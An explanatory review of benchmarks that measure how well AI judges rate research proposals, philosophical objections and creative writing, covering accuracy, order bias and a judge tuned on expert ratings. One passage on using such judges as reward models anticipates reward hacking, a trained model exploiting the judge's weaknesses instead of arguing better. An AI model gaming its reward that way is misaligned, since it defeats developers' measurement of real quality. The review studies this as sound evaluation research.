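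| Judge | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

The rubric raised the average for these five judges from 47% to 55%. Adding examples to the rubric left the average unchanged, because gains for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol offset a large loss for Opus 5. Most of the differences within a row are small enough to be due to chance, but expert judgements on 30 questions did not reliably help, which fits what Bavaresco and colleagues found about worked examples in other tasks.

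The judges' written reasons suggest why. With examples in the prompt, they often looked for simple patterns in what a researcher liked. One judge noted that a researcher tended to mark down proposals that relied on synthetic data, and used this to choose between two new ones. Such a rule may be a good way to predict that researcher's scores, which is what the prompt asked for. But Baig and colleagues regard it as overfitting, because they want a judge with general research taste, and they chose the rubric-only prompt for the main results. Otherwise, Kimi K3's 66% with both the rubric and examples would have been the top score among these five.

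### What the judges weighed wrongly

Under the rubric, neither the researchers nor the judges were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the motivating question, but the judges did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the judges' written reasons rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. The next table shows the results, in percent, after Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt.

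| Judge | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 65 | 33 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 59 | 61 | 33 | 44 |
| Opus 5 | 52 | 59 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 49 | 28 | 50 |

When the judges could see the question, all five did worse than guessing on same-question pairs, tending to prefer the proposal that the researcher had scored lower. Hiding the question raised their average accuracy by 17 percentage points, which is about three more correct choices per judge because there are only 18 such pairs. They still did only about as well as guessing, while other researchers agreed with 82% of these labels. The judges' attention to the question explains why they did worse than chance, but not why they couldn't pick the better proposal when the question was hidden.

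Baig and colleagues got a better clue to what the five judges were missing by asking them separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The judges' own preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings had little to do with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' labels better (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly correlated with their own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12). So the judges could partly recognise a quality that went with the researchers' choices, but made little use of it. Asking a judge to give novelty more weight would be an easy experiment, though it would need new pairs, because the idea came from these ones.

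Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the proposals. The probability Qwen3.7-Max assigned to a proposal changed by 25 percentage points on average when the two swapped places. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency, since sending the same prompt again changed it by 16 points. Fable's answers changed by only four points in either case. Judges more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the final scores average over both orders.

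### Whether the comparison with people is fair

One reader of the results objected online that the researchers had talked to one another before settling their scores, while the models had not. Without discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the reader thought it misleading to conclude that models do worse than human researchers.

The team accepted both facts. It replied that the people who checked each label had not taken part in the conversation behind it, and that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from instructions to imitate a discussion. It also granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

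The benchmark's own data support the objection. Before discussion, researchers who were confident and had scored two proposals at least two points apart agreed with others 59% of the time when the questions were different and 46% when they were the same. A lone researcher may be no better at this than Fable. The researchers' figures aren't strictly comparable with Fable's, because they come from different pairs and because disagreement before discussion reflects errors by both researchers. Baig and colleagues could settle this by scoring the judgements researchers made on the 92 pairs before discussion, or by letting several models debate each pair.

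Another reader argued that neither the people nor the models had enough to work with. Ten minutes is a short time to assess a research plan, and the models could not search the web. Search might matter a good deal, because the rubric penalised already published ideas, and unfamiliarity with earlier work caused 9% of the researchers' disagreements. With more time and a literature search, both people and models might do better, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

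A third objection was that a test of taste in safety research may also help developers improve research taste in general, and so speed up the AI development that safety research is trying to keep pace with. The team replied that it is unclear how much improvement on one such benchmark carries over to others, and that a set of 92 pairs matters mostly as an example of how to collect better labels. The team conceded that AI capabilities researchers could use the method too.

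### What the labels leave out

The filters remove much of what makes choosing projects difficult. Of the 135 proposals, 85 appear in none of the final pairs. A pair enters the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident and saw a difference of at least two points, while a committee choosing projects probably spends most of its time on proposals that look about equally good. Mistakes on near-ties usually matter little, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. But when two proposals both get a 3 because nobody knows whether their methods will work, one may turn out far better than the other, and TASTE can't show whether a judge would spot it.

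The labels also come from few people. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, and three, including that one, set 79. Other researchers mostly agreed with the labels, but for 16 pairs most of their comparisons went against the label.

Even unanimous experts can be wrong about how a project will turn out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites earlier work in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. Baig and colleagues saw a modest example of the limits of expert review in December 2025, when they entered two proposals written by a language model in a real selection round for the Anthropic fellowship. The proposals came last and 37th out of 74, and none of the selectors noticed that a model had written them.

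Some other benchmarks replace opinions about proposals with something observable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a research problem and measures how much computing its experiments need to reach an expert's score. A researcher who reaches it with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. This requires a problem with a measurable score, which much safety research lacks. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gain citations. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that includes the LMCA dataset, which keeps expert ratings but applies them to arguments instead of proposals.

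The published TASTE scores only cover models released through July 2026, but newer models have taken related tests. Kanke had six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed and ranked five small experiments for each paper, and other AI agents then attempted every experiment. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable ones more often than random picks would have been, but there was no evidence that they were better than the experiments the models had written down first. Three AI auditors decided which experiment was most valuable, so this test also depends on the taste of AI judges.

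*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six current models with papers that researchers later published. In blinded reviews, experts rated the models' proposals below the real papers, with the largest gap in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models were pursuing weaker directions rather than good ones that people had overlooked. This measures how well models propose research, but a model could be better at recognising good ideas than at producing them. The reviewers were also only predicting success, so their ratings have the same limitation as TASTE's labels.

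## Training a judge of philosophical and strategic arguments

No experiment will show whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, whereas people can eventually test a research proposal by carrying it out. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Much of the planning for risks from advanced AI is also conceptual.

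Cooper and colleagues therefore have experts grade arguments instead of conclusions. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that it has trouble with infinite amounts of happiness, and that this hardly matters to somebody who defends it only for finite cases. Raters estimate how far an objection should lower the confidence of somebody who initially found the position convincing, without having to decide whether the position is true.

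### The ratings in LMCA

The resulting dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Many positions come from books, blogs and student coursework, and language models wrote many of the objections. Even a short objection takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

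One position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise contains one, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The table shows the ratings by Emery Cooper, the main rater, on LMCA's seven criteria, each scored from 0 to 1.

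| Criterion | What it measures | Objection to first premise | Objection to second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing | 0 | 0 |
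| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

The objection to the first premise fails because a report of what somebody believes is a plain fact. All three human raters gave this objection an overall score of 0.05 or less, and gave the other objection at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4 gave the failed objection 0.9.

To set the overall rating, raters multiply centrality by strength, which estimates how much of the position the objection refutes, and then adjust the result for insight, clarity and errors. Raters often reach similar products from different centrality and strength scores. For an objection to approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and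 0.32), and both raters gave an overall rating of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products.

### How far the experts agree

To measure agreement, four researchers rated the same 52 objections without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

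Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences on each criterion, with half the weight on the overall rating. Before the discussion, individual raters differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, differed from it by 0.17. This comparison favours the raters, because their revised ratings are part of the average.

Comparing people's separate ratings avoids this problem. On the 209 objections that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated by then, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other researchers were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. Agreement between the researchers was much better than in TASTE, where researchers who hadn't talked to each other agreed barely more often than chance. But LMCA's objections range from worthless to decisive, while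 TASTE's proposals had already passed several rounds of selection.

The discussions give some direct support to the idea behind LMCA. Raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct still agreed closely on how strong the objection was. Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text, and by the end only three were still larger than 0.3.

The idea fails in one of those three cases. The position was that only interference by other people can make somebody unfree. The objection was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because the objection is convincing only to readers who share that intuition. Those readers probably also reject the position, so it is hard to rate the objection without taking a side.

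This agreement is limited evidence for two other reasons. The raters worked together on the project, so they may share habits that other philosophers lack. Cooper also rechecked some of the ratings on which she differed most from the best AI judges, so the revised ratings are not fully independent of the models. The dataset keeps the original ratings.

### Scores on LMCA and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

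Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a model's LMCA score as 100 times the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Rating every objection too high by the same amount doesn't lower this score. That matters because in 2025 only a few leading models had a smaller mean squared error than a judge that gave every objection the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

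The experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Cooper and colleagues expect that a model could score about 100 on both of these, which gives the index a ceiling of:

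0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. To reach that total, it needed at least about 56 on LMCA, even with perfect scores on the other two parts. The best LMCA score of any model was well below 85. DTBench has little room left to measure improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI. Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to reach its limit around August 2027.

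### Tuning a judge on the ratings

All of these models worked from a prompt. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post from the LMCA project, describes an attempt to train a judge on the experts' ratings. The team chose Qwen 3.6-27B, which is much smaller than the leading models, and had it rate each objection without writing any reasoning first.

The reasoning was left out for two reasons. First, written reasoning takes a lot of compute and varies from one attempt to the next, so a stable rating takes several attempts. An attempt can also end without a rating. In tests for *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used part of LMCA, most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers hit a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) before the model finished reasoning. Second, training a model to reason well would require examples of good reasoning, and experts need far longer to write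 those than to give a rating.

The judge's prompt instead requests a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the team could read off the probability of each digit and take the average:

rating = sum over the ten digits of (digit × its probability)

If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 2, 0.3 to 3 and 0.2 to 7, the rating is 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 3.3. The same prompt always produces the same rating.

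Training only on this average would allow odd solutions. A model could express a rating of 4 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 8, for example. The team therefore gave it a target probability for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating corresponds to 4, the target is highest at 4, a little lower at 3 and 5, and close to zero at 9. Training then reduced the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the target:

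loss = −sum over the ten digits of (target probability × log of the model's probability)

The bell curve also penalizes near misses only slightly, which is sensible because the experts' own ratings are uncertain. The team trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones.

They repeated the training on five splits of the data into training and test sets, going through each training set three times. One training set had 343 objections. They compared the trained model with the untuned Qwen and two prompted models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned in writing and rated each objection three times.

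The measure was weighted pairwise ranking error, which averages a penalty over every pair of objections to the same position. The penalty is zero if the judge ranks the pair as the expert did, the difference between the expert's two ratings if the judge reverses the pair, and half that difference if the judge rates the two equally. Suppose the expert rates three objections 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. If the judge reverses only the last two, the error is (0 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.10. If it reverses only the top two, the error is 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.17. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of LMCA.

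Tuning reduced the error on held-out objections in all five divisions. It closed about half the gap between the untuned Qwen and Opus 4.8, and often brought Qwen level with Sonnet 4.5. The team then trained longer on one division, going through the data twelve times. They set aside a quarter of the training positions to check progress, so this model learned from only 262 objections. The table gives this model's ranking error on the test set and on a Mandarin translation of it.

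| Test set | Untuned | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Additional training cut the error in English by more than half, so the main results probably understate what tuning can do. But this result comes from one division of the data, and the other four might improve less.

The comparison with Opus also involves more than model size, because Qwen was trained on hundreds of expert ratings and Opus on none of them. The post reports no test in which the prompted models saw the same ratings as worked examples. Such examples didn't reliably help in TASTE, but LMCA's raters agree with one another more than TASTE's do, so a model may be able to learn more from their ratings.

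### Testing for style

Cooper and colleagues warn that the objections in LMCA written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A judge that learned to recognise the researchers' prose would therefore rank many pairs correctly without following the arguments.

Most of the gain from tuning came from weak objections, which are mainly model-written. The next table covers the objections that the expert rated 0.1 or lower in one test set.

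| Written by | Number | Average rating, untuned | Rated 0.9 or higher, untuned | Rated 0.9 or higher, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untuned Qwen may have given high ratings to fluent, confident prose. Another possible reason, according to the team, is that judge models had helped select the model-written objections for LMCA, so the dataset contains a disproportionate number of bad arguments that judge models rate highly. The fall to 0% does not by itself show that the judge got better at telling good arguments from bad, because lowering all its ratings would produce the same result. The ranking error is more informative because lowering every rating equally leaves the order unchanged.

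To test the effect of style more directly, the team had the judges rate reworded versions of the objections. The tuned judge kept its advantage over the untuned one, and both gave the reworded objections nearly the same ratings as the originals. The tuned judge therefore didn't rely on memorised phrases. Tuning didn't produce this consistency, though, because the untuned judge was already as consistent.

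Translation is a harder test because it replaces every word. After three passes, the tuned judge did worse than the untuned one on Mandarin translations in two of the five divisions. The result after twelve passes suggests that three were too few, though the team ran the twelve-pass test on only one division.

Rewording and translation leave some superficial features unchanged. A long objection usually stays long, and a generic complaint that a position "ignores important complexities" stays generic. The team accepts that the judge may still rely on cues like these. A better test of whether the judge responds to the argument would use a set of paired objections with the same style but different substance, like the two about Aunt Dahlia. Those two open with the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they attack, but one is worthless and the other is decisive.

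### An ability brought out or a habit taught

The team concludes that models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning, meaning they can already judge arguments better than their ordinary answers suggest. Another possibility is that the tuned judge learned the habits of one small group of raters.

The small amount of data favours the team's reading, because 262 sets of numbers with no explanations are unlikely to have taught a model philosophy from scratch. Studies of other tasks make it plausible that a little training can bring out a lot of existing ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full training. *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new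 one, and sometimes only a single example.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how so little data can be enough. Suppose a model can already rate objections by fluency, by popularity, by whether the model agrees with them, or by whether they refute the position. If these four methods give different ratings for the same objection, one expert rating of it is enough to show which method is wanted, and the model doesn't have to learn the method itself.

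They also propose a way to measure how much a model learned. Each training label takes some number of bits to encode, and the less the model expected the label, the more bits it takes. Excess description length is the total number of bits for the labels when the model first sees them, minus the number that the same number of new labels would take after training. If four labels take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and a new label takes 1 bit after training, the model has absorbed 7 − 4 = 3 bits. A large improvement from few bits suggests that the model already had the ability. The post on the tuned judge doesn't report this measure, but the team could calculate it from the training records and the test loss. Training on 10, 30 and 100 ratings would be a simpler check, since most of the gain should come early if the ability was already there.

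Donoway and colleagues warn that early gains can also come from learning the format of the answers. This probably explains only a small part of the gain here. In a small preliminary test, the untuned Qwen had an error of 0.108 when it gave only a digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first, so the unfamiliar format cost it little. Three passes of training reduced the error by 0.035 on the division in the table. (Opus 4.8 lost more without reasoning, going from 0.050 to 0.065.)

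None of this shows that the ability was good judgement in general. A model that has read a lot of philosophy can probably imitate many kinds of critic, and it might only learn from a few hundred ratings which one to imitate. Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 objections, so the tuned judge may be applying her particular standard. For example, raters using the rubric are supposed to read positions fairly literally and give no credit for appeals to authority, and other philosophers might not follow either rule.

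The agreement between Cooper and her colleagues suggests that much of her standard is shared, at least within the team. LMCA also contains about 700 ratings by other people, which would allow a direct test. If tuning on Cooper's ratings moved the judge as far toward the other raters as toward Cooper, it would have learned something they have in common, but if it moved only toward Cooper, it would have learned her habits. Ratings from philosophers who had no part in writing the rubric would make an even better test.

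### From judge to reward model

The team hopes to use judges like this as reward models for training other models to argue well. They haven't tried it yet, and they expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which a model exploits a judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better.

The judge suits this purpose in some ways, because it is cheap, it gives the same rating every time, and a model would gain little by merely rewording an argument. But most of the judge's improvement came from recognising very bad objections, and a model in training would probably soon stop writing those. The model's reward would then depend on how the judge compares decent arguments with good ones. The experts are also less sure about those comparisons. Cooper and colleagues found that when two ratings of strength fell between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes couldn't find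 a concrete reason for the difference.

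## Judging creative writing

The judge of arguments learned from a few hundred ratings, nearly all by one person. Fiction has far more labels because readers vote on stories online, but votes can depend on when a story appeared or how long it is, as well as how good it is. Two benchmarks handle this problem differently, and they report very different results for prompted judges (general-purpose models given instructions but no training for the task). The best prompted judge agrees with readers on 73% of pairs on one benchmark, while prompted judges average 53.9% on the other, barely better than guessing.

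### Learning from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas, other users write the stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the story with more votes, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing story, Satan defeats God for good, and the scene turns out to be a room in an asylum.

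To make the votes a better guide to quality, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, as well as very short and very long ones. They then paired the remaining stories and kept a pair only if the newer story had at least a third more votes than the older one. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so a newer story that is ahead has overcome a disadvantage.

Even then, the longer story won 65% of the pairs, which would have taught a judge to prefer length. Fein and colleagues therefore deleted pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length, such as 200 words. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

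The controls mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% on the test pairs. Another, trained with the timing rule but without balanced lengths, reached 70% and had a strong bias toward longer stories. Both were trained on at least nine times as many pairs as LitBench provides.

Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of judge. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each story separately, and training pushes the winner's score above the loser's by reducing this quantity:

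loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower. The other kind, a generative reward model, reads both stories and answers A or B, either immediately or after writing out its reasons. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the votes.

| Judge | Agreement with votes (%) |
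|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73 |
| Generative reward model, reasons first | 72 |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 78 |

Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from well below the leading prompted judges to five points above the best of them. The trained judge did worse when it wrote out its reasons, possibly because it learned to reason from GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with only 70% of the votes. Fein and colleagues did not have people judge the test pairs, so there is no human agreement rate to compare with the 78%.

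The 2025 version of *LitBench*, by Fein, Russo and colleagues, also tested its Bradley–Terry reward model on new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 crowdworkers compared these two stories, they chose the one the model rated best 56.4% of the time. The model had therefore learned something that applies beyond Reddit, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. Individual readers' choices are noisier than vote totals, which accounts for some of the drop from 78% on the Reddit data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, did no better than chance on these AI-written stories.

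### Taking out the errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges do when neither text has obvious mistakes. For its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, two writing instructors planned tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and 20 language models wrote five answers to each task. One task was to write a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task.

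Eleven trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores were at least a point apart, and the lengths didn't differ too much. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. The length control was looser than LitBench's. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792.

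Fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9% on these pairs, and seven reward models averaged 58.2%. Ying and colleagues did not train the reward models on the new data. Four of the reward models, including one that Nvidia built for mathematics, give a score directly, and those four averaged 52.7%. The other three write out their reasoning before judging. One of these, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, had the best result of any model, 81.8% in English, and scored 73.3% in Chinese.

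Ying and colleagues suggest that judging writing may require explicit reasoning, but their evidence is thin. The other two reward models that reason before judging scored between 50% and 63%. Prompted models designed to reason at length did no better than the rest, and in LitBench reasoning made the trained judge worse. The published scores may also contain a copying error, since two unrelated reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres.

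Scores varied widely between genres, as the table shows for five models in English (in percent).

| Model | Poetry | Fiction | Scripts | All genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 80 | 66 | 35 | 66 |
| OpenAI o3, prompted | 72 | 47 | 22 | 48 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, prompted | 68 | 71 | 57 | 69 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, reward model | 72 | 63 | 78 | 63 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 92 | 90 | 86 | 82 |

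Ying and colleagues take these swings as a sign that models rely on superficial features of each genre. But some of the swings are probably noise, because judging from the percentages, there seem to have been only about 25 pairs of English poems and 23 pairs of English scripts. On Chinese poetry, one reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, which probably means 2 and 9 correct out of 11.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the English scripts, where 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% and the average was 32%. The judges seem to have shared a preference that the annotators lacked. The annotators' guidelines for scripts mentioned stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance. But most of the judges scored above 50% on the few Chinese scripts, so the problem may be specific to these English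 pairs.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The headline figures exaggerate the gap because one is a best score and the other an average. LitBench's ten prompted judges averaged 67%, and the best prompted judge on WritingPreferenceBench reached 69% in English. But models tested on both did much worse on WritingPreferenceBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. The wider range of genres doesn't explain the drop, since on English fiction alone DeepSeek-R1 scored only 41% and o4-mini 56%.

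When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their own pairs, they found that the losing stories were more often dry or confusing, while the winners tended to have a twist or a good joke. Bad grammar and incoherence didn't generally distinguish the losers. So the main reason for the gap probably isn't the one Ying and colleagues give, which is that models have mostly learned to detect errors and struggle once the errors are gone.

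A more likely reason is that people wrote LitBench's stories and language models wrote WritingPreferenceBench's texts. Stories by different people on a public forum probably vary more than leading models' texts that have all passed the same filter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit this explanation. It was the best prompted judge of human stories but did no better than chance on AI-written texts.

The judges' instructions also differed. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the best one for each family of models. Half of these prompts asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which is what the labels record. Ying and colleagues' annotators had eight hours of training and detailed guidelines for each genre, but their judges all got the same general prompt, which didn't include the guidelines.

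The reward models' results, like the prompted judges', are not comparable across the two benchmarks. LitBench's 78% is for reward models trained on tens of thousands of examples of one forum's preferences, while WritingPreferenceBench's 58.2% is for reward models built for other purposes and applied to creative writing.

### Newer judges on the same texts

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) included 526 of Ying and colleagues' pairs in LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of long texts. They tested mostly newer judges, with and without a rubric, and showed each pair in both orders. The last column gives the share of pairs on which a judge without a rubric changed its preference when the texts swapped places.

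| Judge | Accuracy, no rubric (%) | Accuracy, rubric (%) | Changed after swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 64 | 64 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 62 | 61 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59 | 58 | 18 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59 | 59 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56 | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 57 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 51 | 79 |

The average was about 58% with or without the rubric, only slightly better than the 53.9% that Ying and colleagues' judges scored on the full set. The newest and strongest general models weren't the best judges.

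Several judges were very sensitive to the order of the two texts. Lukassen and colleagues found almost no position bias in their 2026 judges, so long texts may bring the problem back. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the figures here include changes of verdict that might have occurred even if the judge had read the pair twice in the same order.

A changed verdict counts as one right answer and one wrong one, which pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs, and these contributed 31 points of its 58% accuracy. The other 27 points came from the 38% of pairs it judged consistently, so it was right on roughly 72% of those. The same calculation gives about 57% for Kimi-K2.6, even though it was the most consistent judge. A team using DeepSeek-V4-Flash could treat its changed verdicts as ties and put more trust in the rest, but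 this wouldn't help much with Kimi-K2.6.

GPT-5.2 may have scored low partly because it lacked context. It did far better in Feng and colleagues' tests when it had a reference text, but Chen and colleagues had no suitable reference texts for creative writing. Chen and colleagues also did not test Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3, the two best judges of research proposals on TASTE, so stronger models may do better on fiction.

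### Asking for "creative" and asking for "better"

Pairwise tests can miss tendencies that a judge shows when it scores stories one at a time. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people rate 200 short stories on creativity and ten related qualities, using a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the stories came from r/WritingPrompts and half from five recent language models. The judge, an older open model called Llama 3.3 70B, rated each quality separately without being told who wrote the story.

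Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure agreement on the human-written stories. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the judge and the people, it was 0.31 for elaboration (how detailed a story is), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, which is about what random ratings would give. A tau of 0.23 means the same order on about 62% of pairs, which is similar to the better scores in LongJudgeBench.

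These figures may understate the judge's ability. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, from a mix of specialists and members of the public, and the study doesn't report how well the raters agreed. Most raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in translation.

The result for AI-written stories depends less on this noise. The judge gave all 100 the top mark for creativity, so its scores couldn't distinguish good AI stories from bad ones. People gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could be chance. Tutone and colleagues describe the judge as biased towards AI writing, but people's average ratings also favoured the AI stories on ten of the 11 qualities. The judge mainly exaggerated a small preference.

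One possible cause is that training a model to be an assistant makes it prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stories the models wrote became more predictable with training. When the models judged which of two stories was "better", training did not clearly increase their preference for the more predictable one, though the data don't rule out an increase of up to about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

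The wording of the question had a much larger effect. As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired each of 60 stories with a copy that had its words in random order. They asked each model which text was "more creative" and, separately, which was "better". The table shows how often each model chose the intact story.

| Judge | "More creative" (%) | "Better" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before assistant training | 95 | 100 |
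| OLMo-2, after imitating example answers | 47 | 97 |
| OLMo-2, after training on preferences | 47 | 98 |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48 | 98 |
| Zephyr, before assistant training | 88 | 97 |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13 | 88 |
| Zephyr, after training on preferences | 40 | 98 |

After learning to imitate example answers, Zephyr chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it was treating "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Most of the other trained models tended to answer "A" whichever text came first. The question about "better" text contained a grammatical mistake ("more better"), but the two models they retested with correct wording still passed.

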